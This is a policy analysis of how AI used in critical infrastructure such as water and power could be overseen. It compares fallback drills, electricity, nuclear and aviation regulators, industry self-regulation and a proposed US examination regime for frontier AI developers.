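Small operators would find such duties hardest to meet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations Sprint* (2026) is a 100-day volunteer project on small, medium-sized and rural operators whose services keep people alive. The organisers will publish their findings after it ends on 10 December. They point out that much cybersecurity advice suits large companies that want to protect data, while these operators mainly need to keep water or power flowing. They suggest adding engineering safeguards or removing connections and complexity, and running a "Day Without Internet" drill in which staff operate the service manually.

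Extra staffing for manual operation can cost a small water company far more than drills. Suppose a company has 5,000 customers and pays workers $50 an hour. Two full-day drills a year for six workers would cost $4,800, or about $1 per customer. If manual operation requires one more person on duty at all times, the extra 8,760 hours a year would cost $438,000, or about $88 per customer. A company with 500,000 customers could add the same position for less than $1 per customer.

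Companies can afford the drills but may not be able to afford the permanent staff. Neighbouring companies could share trained workers, although this works badly if they all lose the same AI product at once. Governments could pay for shared simulators or a regional reserve of staff. A regulator could also require less of companies whose failure would affect few people, as DORA does for some small financial firms. But a small water company may supply the only hospital in its area, so its customer count is a poor measure of the consequences of its failure.

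A small operator can also take the cheaper option of keeping AI out of its essential functions. If a water company uses AI to draft reports and schedule maintenance, but not to control its pumps, it can keep running the pumps as usual when the AI fails.

### When people can no longer take over

Manual operation may stop being possible. Some tasks were always too fast for people, such as disconnecting a faulty line within a fraction of a second. Others become unmanageable as the number of devices grows. A few engineers can switch a few dozen lines, but they cannot individually adjust a million batteries and solar panels. Companies also replace valves and breakers that people can operate by hand, and the employees who remember the old procedures retire.

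This is a good objection to always requiring manual control, but it does not show that fallbacks are pointless. *Assured autonomy* argues that faster control calls for methods that are deterministic, certifiable, and designed to keep within the grid's limits. Such conventional automation could take over the fast work while people choose its settings. For example, the batteries might follow a fixed schedule while the company keeps larger reserves. Service would continue, though it would cost more and might use less solar power.

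An operator may also find that no fallback can maintain the service, and it should discover this before dismantling the old method. The transmission company could adopt a rule against removing a manual control, canceling a conventional program or cutting a control-room position until staff have passed a full drill without it. Keeping both methods for an extra year or two costs money, and some of that spending will prove unnecessary, but rebuilding a control room's lost skills during a blackout would be far harder.

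## Who holds the powers, compared with existing regulators

A fallback drill protects the public only if someone can require it and act on a bad result. Electricity regulators could do both at the hypothetical transmission company, but they have no authority over the vendor that built its assistant or the developer that trained the model. A government AI office may understand the model well but have no experience with control rooms. Powers over the vendor and developer could go to existing sector regulators, a central government AI body, accredited private auditors, or an industry self-regulatory organisation.

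| | Sector regulator | Government AI body | Accredited private auditors | Self-regulatory organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise in the service | High | Low | Varies by firm | High if operators run it, low if developers do |
| Expertise in AI | Low | High, but hard to retain | Potentially high | High if developers run it |
| Access to the model | None by right | By agreement in Britain and the US | By contract | Whatever members agree to |
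| Power to compel | Strong over operators, none over developers | None in Britain or the US | None | Fines or expulsion, if the law makes membership compulsory |
| Independence | Fair | Exposed to changes of government | Weak if the client pays | Weak without public supervision |
| Speed | Years for a standard, days for an emergency order | Weeks for an evaluation | Weeks to months | Fast when members agree |

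These entries are judgements, and legislation could change several of them. Congress could add a one-sentence provision to a law giving CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, a legal right of access to models, but teaching its staff how a power grid fails would take much longer.

### How an electricity standard comes into force

In August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Congress responded in 2005 by making reliability standards for the main power grid mandatory. NERC, a non-profit corporation, writes the standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them.

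1. Someone requests a standard, or FERC orders NERC to write one on a particular subject.
2. A team made up mostly of industry engineers writes a draft, and NERC publishes it for comment, usually for 45 days.
3. Utilities and other interested parties vote in ten groups, such as transmission owners, generators and large customers. The draft needs two-thirds of the weighted vote, and often fails the first time.
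4. NERC's board adopts the standard and submits it to FERC.
5. FERC approves the standard or sends it back. It cannot rewrite the text itself.
6. Utilities get time to comply, after which NERC and its six regional partners audit them. Penalties can exceed $1.5 million per day for each violation.

A recent security standard, CIP-015, shows how long this takes. It requires utilities to monitor traffic inside their most important control networks, where an intruder might otherwise go unnoticed.

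| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January 2023 | FERC orders NERC to write the standard |
| June 2024 | NERC submits it |
| June 2025 | FERC approves it |
| October 2028 | Control centres must comply |
| October 2030 | Other covered sites must comply |

Control centres therefore have five years and eight months from the order to comply. In February 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the hacking ability of AI models was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would double about 14 times in that period.

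More than half of the delay gives utilities time to buy and install equipment, and NERC can write a standard much faster in an emergency. After a rifle attack disabled 17 transformers at a California substation in 2013, FERC gave NERC 90 days to write a standard on physical security. NERC finished in 11 weeks, and FERC approved the standard six months later. NERC can also send utilities an alert within days. The recommendations in an alert are not binding, but utilities must report what they have done in response to the more serious alerts.

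The vote brings practical knowledge into a standard, but it also lets companies resist one they dislike. In 2024 a standard that FERC had ordered for solar, wind and battery plants failed to win enough votes, and NERC's board had to use special powers to finish it on time. NERC is thus partly a self-regulatory organisation, but a federal regulator can order it to act.

No American AI body has the power that NERC and FERC have to impose binding technical rules and fine companies for breaking them. But NERC and FERC have authority over only the users, owners and operators of the main grid. When FERC ordered a standard on supply-chain security in 2016, it placed duties on utilities but none on their vendors. A utility has to obtain a vendor's cooperation by contract, which is difficult when the real supplier is an AI developer with a billion users.

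A slow process can still produce useful rules about AI if they don't depend on a particular model. For example, a standard could require every control centre to run for a set time without its AI systems, which would make as much sense in 2030 as today, whereas a limit based on a benchmark score would be obsolete before FERC approved it.

### Licensing reactors and aircraft

NERC's standards apply to companies that are already operating, whereas a licensing regulator can stop a company from starting. For example, nobody may run a commercial reactor in the United States without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The applicant has to show that the plant will be safe, and uncertainty counts against the application.

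Once a nuclear plant is running, NRC inspectors work there full time, and the law requires the operator to give them immediate access equivalent to that of its regular employees. Proposals for embedded AI evaluators include almost the same access, but Anthropic's evaluators would have it only because the company promised it.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies the design of an aircraft, the factory that builds it, the airline that flies it and the pilots. It can therefore trace a fault found in flight back to the aircraft's design. No AI oversight body has authority over the whole chain from the developer of an AI system to the control room staff who use it.

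The European Commission's AI Office comes closest to a licensing regulator for models. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and impose fines. But developers do not need the Commission's permission before releasing a model.

Licensing is slow. The application for two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia took almost four years, from 2008 to 2012. The FAA estimates five to nine years to certify a new type of aircraft. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on new reactor applications within 18 months, but most frontier models stay at the frontier for less time than that.

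A deeper problem with the analogy to aircraft is that nobody knows what the equivalent of a wing's test load would be for a language model. Engineers can bend a wing until it carries 150% of the greatest load they expect in service, and the result applies to every wing of that design. A single language model may also advise a control room, a hospital and a bank, whereas an aircraft has one main purpose.

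Regulators with licensing powers come to depend on the companies they license. The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work because it lacks the staff. A House committee concluded in 2020 that the agency had delegated too much to Boeing before the two 737 MAX crashes. An AI licensing body would face a worse shortage, since developers employ most of the people who understand frontier models.

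Legal independence can also weaken. Presidents traditionally left NRC commissioners in place until their terms ended, but President Trump dismissed one in June 2025. A president might do the same to members of an independent AI commission.

### Peer review in the nuclear industry

The nuclear industry also inspects itself. Operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Every US company that runs a commercial reactor belongs to it. About every two years, a team that includes experienced staff from other companies visits each plant, watches people work and grades the plant from 1 to 5.

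INPO's grades are confidential, so staff can talk more freely than they might to a regulator. INPO cannot close a plant, but it can embarrass a chief executive in front of other chief executives, and the industry's mutual insurer takes its assessments into account. After the NRC shut down Peach Bottom, where control-room staff had slept on duty, INPO sent the owner's board a scathing letter about management, and the company's two top executives left within months.

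No AI organisation regularly sends engineers from one developer to inspect another. Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, but a one-off exchange of test results reveals little about how staff respond to alarms. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer that would enforce standards, organise peer review of incidents and pool safety research. Developers would then have money at stake in each other's conduct, as nuclear operators do.

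INPO worked in conditions that AI developers don't share. Its founding members were mostly regional monopolies, so a utility in Ohio lost nothing by teaching one in Florida how to train its staff. AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods. Nuclear operators also feared that another accident anywhere would close all their plants, while an AI developer might gain customers from a rival's accident. The NRC also backed INPO throughout and could close a plant that ignored its peers.

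Peer review among utilities looks more promising. Transmission companies seldom compete for customers, and an engineer from one control room would quickly notice if staff in another accepted all of the AI's recommendations within seconds.

### What inspectors can verify

Rost's April 2026 study of AI governance compares six arrangements on six criteria. Four of them apply most directly to infrastructure. Accountability means that an independent body can get information, demand an explanation and impose consequences. Corrigibility is the external power to correct or halt an AI system. Non-domination means that affected people can contest decisions. Resilience is the ability to keep working under stress. The table omits the study's case on criminal sentencing.

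| Arrangement | Accountability | Corrigibility | Non-domination | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical device regulation | Strong | Strong | Adequate | Strained |
| EU AI Act | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate |
| Nuclear safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Strong | Strained | Strained | Adequate |
| AISI | Adequate | Failing | Strained | Strained |
| Developers' voluntary commitments | Failing | Strained | Failing | Failing |

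The medical device regulator does well because it can recall products. AISI fails on corrigibility because it cannot demand access to a model, require changes or block a release. Developers' voluntary commitments rate slightly better on this because a company can correct its own model. Legal powers are not enough without staff and authorities to use them. The device regulator has lost about 15% of its workforce, and by early 2025 only 3 of the EU's 27 member states had designated both of the authorities they needed.

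One person assigned all the study's ratings, and the study includes no electricity or financial regulator. The effect of more capable AI cannot be separated from that of weaker institutions in these cases, because the arrangements for the most capable models are also the newest and most voluntary. The study is more useful for identifying what each arrangement lacks than for ranking the arrangements.

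People often propose the IAEA as a model for international AI oversight. Its inspectors can count centrifuges, measure isotopes and detect traces of nuclear material without being better physicists than the people they inspect. An AI evaluation can show that a model has an ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. An AI agency modeled on the IAEA would therefore lack the kind of measurements that IAEA inspections depend on.

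Sector regulators' lack of AI expertise would be a serious problem if they had to certify new models as safe to release, but it matters less for imposing temporary limits and inspecting fallback drills. An electricity inspector can watch staff disconnect an AI assistant and run the grid for two hours, then compare the breaker log with the staff's account. Rost observes that a regulator can order a system shut down without understanding its internal architecture.

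### The American arrangement in late 2026

The US government has mostly relied on cooperation with developers. The June 2026 executive order (Federal Register, 2026) assigned the work on releasing frontier models to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA, none of which regulates the power grid.

A second order, on 29 September, changed only vocabulary, making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). On the same day, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers.

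| Layer | Who does the work | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company's own controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment, and prevent unintended access to other systems |
| 2 | An internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems |
| 3 | An independent auditor or evaluator | Assess the controls from outside |
| 4 | An independent committee of the board | Receive reports from the other layers and ensure that the company acts |

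Large banks organise their risk controls in a similar way, but they also have supervisors that can overrule their boards. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to put the measures into law.

Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and a former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The force is supposed to put the accord into practice, and Clayton may allow industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities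 for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

#### A self-regulatory organisation for AI

The usual model for such an organisation is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes rules for American stockbrokers and can fine them. Brokers fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an AI version in July 2026. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this body would vet models before release and could slow the industry if necessary. Participation would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of deploying a model in the United States.

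The strongest argument for this approach is expertise. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, argues that existing government systems cannot detect the main risks of frontier models or judge developers' safeguards (Legal Theory Blog, *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny*, 2026). An industry body could pay competitive salaries and change its tests without waiting for a formal rule.

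In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, three former officials and policy researchers accept the basic form but warn that much depends on the details. They compare evaluators funded by the companies they evaluate to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were paid by the firms they rated. They would fund safety specifications entirely from outside the industry but let developers pay for shared testing equipment.

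They also warn that a body with early access to every leading model would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, a danger with no parallel in stockbroking. Some of its findings would be national security secrets, so a utility might never learn that the model behind its assistant had failed a test.

The law limits how much power a private body can hold. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. NERC's design is legally safer because FERC approves its standards and can review its penalties. A private body overseeing AI would need a similar public supervisor, which Congress has not created.

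Steele (*Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, 2026) accepts a narrow role for self-regulatory organisations but says they should not replace public oversight. Gadinis (*Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, 2026) prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator that the White House controls. Both concerns are reasonable, because a body can lose its independence to the companies it oversees or to the politicians who appoint its leaders.

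#### Councils for infrastructure operators

Operators have a separate forum, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI), which the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) established on 1 July 2026. It replaces a partnership system that DHS abolished in March 2025. In the meantime, some sectors stopped discussing certain sensitive problems with the government, according to Smart Cities Dive.

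The new system allows councils for single sectors, for industries that span several sectors, for regions, and for threats that affect many sectors. CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*, a commentary by a former CISA employee, suggests AI threats as a subject for a cross-sector council. Such a council could bring together a utility, a hospital and a bank that use the same model.

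The councils can only give advice. CISA's director approves and can remove every member, which could make it easier to bring in new companies but also to exclude critics. The notice leaves out many rules on ethics, meetings and records, which should appear in later bylaws, according to HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI*. The notice also lacks the old system's liability protections, so a utility's lawyers may advise against describing a near miss to a council.

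CISA has limited capacity to run this oversight. *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes an agency rebuilding after staff cuts. According to *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026), the agency's October strategic plan mentions AI only briefly but promises guidance on dependence on outside suppliers.

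### The ARI proposal

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published a very different plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, in August 2026. The government would set minimum safety standards for developers and examine the developers from the start, and only the government could impose binding consequences. The plan would cover any developer that has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and has trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ computing operations.

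Examiners would check whether a developer follows its own published safety framework (compliance assurance) and whether that framework meets the federal minimum (adequacy assurance). A private firm could eventually do the compliance work, but the government would never delegate the judgement of adequacy. This division is sensible because an auditor can check whether a company ran a promised test, whereas deciding how much risk the public should bear is a political choice.

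Private verifiers would enter in three phases, separately for each type of risk.

| Phase | Who examines the developer |
|---|---|
| 1 | The government only |
| 2 | The government and one accredited verifier that the developer chooses |
| 3 | One verifier that the developer chooses and one that the government assigns |

The government would still do some of the examinations in every phase, so that its staff could repeat a verifier's work. Fees would pass through a fund that the regulator runs, and no verifier could earn more than a set share of its revenue from any one developer.

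Past failures of private certification explain these precautions. The French company PIP sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone while a German certifier approved its quality system. The certifier announced its visits in advance, and PIP hid the silicone. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that such certifiers had no general duty to inspect devices or make unannounced visits. ARI's second verifier would help only if its contract let it arrive without warning and examine the models as well as the paperwork.

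In an emergency, senior officials could immediately halt development or use of a model. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. These limits would give a developer much better protection than Anthropic had against the June order. The emergency power would rarely be useful in a control room, where an unproven fault can justify a short limit on use.

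ARI's computing threshold may already be too high. Kaplan, of Anthropic, wrote in December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. ARI expects the threshold to become outdated and wants the regulator to replace it with one based on capabilities.

The plan also would not test whether a model gives sound advice in a particular service. Its five types of risk are chemical, nuclear and similar weapons, hacking, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. A model that tends to rely on outdated documents could therefore pass every examination.

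### Regulatory capture, unofficial licensing and resilience

David Sacks called Dario Amodei's November plan for frontier legislation "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. The worry here is that large developers will help write rules that they can afford to follow and smaller rivals cannot.

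The charge should be taken seriously because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all published proposals for the law that would govern them. Spending thresholds exempt small companies at first, but a start-up that grows past them would face requirements its established rivals had helped to design. Rules against models with downloadable weights would also remove a cheap alternative to the large developers' products.

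The objection that industry will capture its overseers applies most directly to a self-regulatory organisation whose members write the rules, and to auditors whose clients choose them. It is weaker against a public body that publishes its reasons and takes advice from operators and customers as well as developers. Leaving developers to police themselves does not avoid capture, since they would then do all the oversight.

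Critics of formal licensing also have to compare it with the de facto licensing that Conner described. ARI claims that the administration regularly prevents releases based on unspecified criteria. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, points readers to another analysis titled "AI Governance by Phone Call". Officials can act quickly by phone and adapt to each case, but they may treat a small developer differently from a large one, and a court cannot easily review a conversation.

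Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan would shift attention away from the developers. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that human and organisational change will determine how quickly it has effects. They urge institutional reform and consider societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

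A water company that can run its pumps by hand is safer from a faulty AI product, a stolen password or a cloud outage, even if no one predicted the danger. Existing regulators can require and inspect such safeguards without access to any AI model.

Resilience cannot fully replace oversight of developers, because a utility that needs two years to replace vulnerable equipment still benefits from a delay in the release of a dangerous model. The two approaches compete for money and political attention, but in practice each reduces the damage when the other fails.

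### The gap between operators and developers

Suppose a government examiner finds in March that a developer's new model often ignores conflicts between documents. The examiner records this as a minor matter because it falls outside the listed types of risk. In April a vendor puts the model into the control-room assistant that 20 utilities use. In May an auditor visits the transmission company and finds its approvals and records in order. Although the examiner and the auditor have both done their jobs, nobody has warned the engineers that the model often ignores these conflicts.

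The developer's regulator doesn't know which utilities use the model, and the electricity regulator doesn't know what the examiner found. Neither has authority over the vendor, even though the vendor chose the model and wrote the software around it.

Early access would close part of the gap. The June executive order provides for 30 days of early access for certain infrastructure operators as well as the government, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Earlier drafts had set 90 days. A large utility could use a month to look for weaknesses in its defences, but a month is too short to finish a silent period in its control room. A small utility might have nobody to run the tests.

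A cross-sector council could pass on warnings, but members would choose what to share. US nuclear law, by contrast, requires companies that supply safety components to reactors to notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission if they learn of a defect that could create a substantial safety hazard. Congress could place a similar duty on vendors whose AI products influence essential services. AI developers would also have to notify vendors of defects in a model, since vendors know which of their products use it.

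European financial regulators oversee critical technology suppliers directly. FERC would need new legislation to oversee AI vendors this way, and if every sector regulator had this power, a vendor serving ten sectors could have ten supervisors. To avoid this, a central AI body could examine each model once and share the results with the sector regulators, which would decide how operators may use the model. The AI Assurance Compact proposes common criteria, agreed between NIST and the sector agencies, that would help the agencies interpret the results consistently.

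These arrangements require a list of which operators use which AI systems. Sector regulators could require operators to report the vendor, developer and model version behind each important AI system, and to update the entry after every change. The central body could search the combined list when it found a fault. An attacker who obtained the list could see which utilities share a weakness, so the regulators would have to protect it at least as carefully as utilities protect their network plans.
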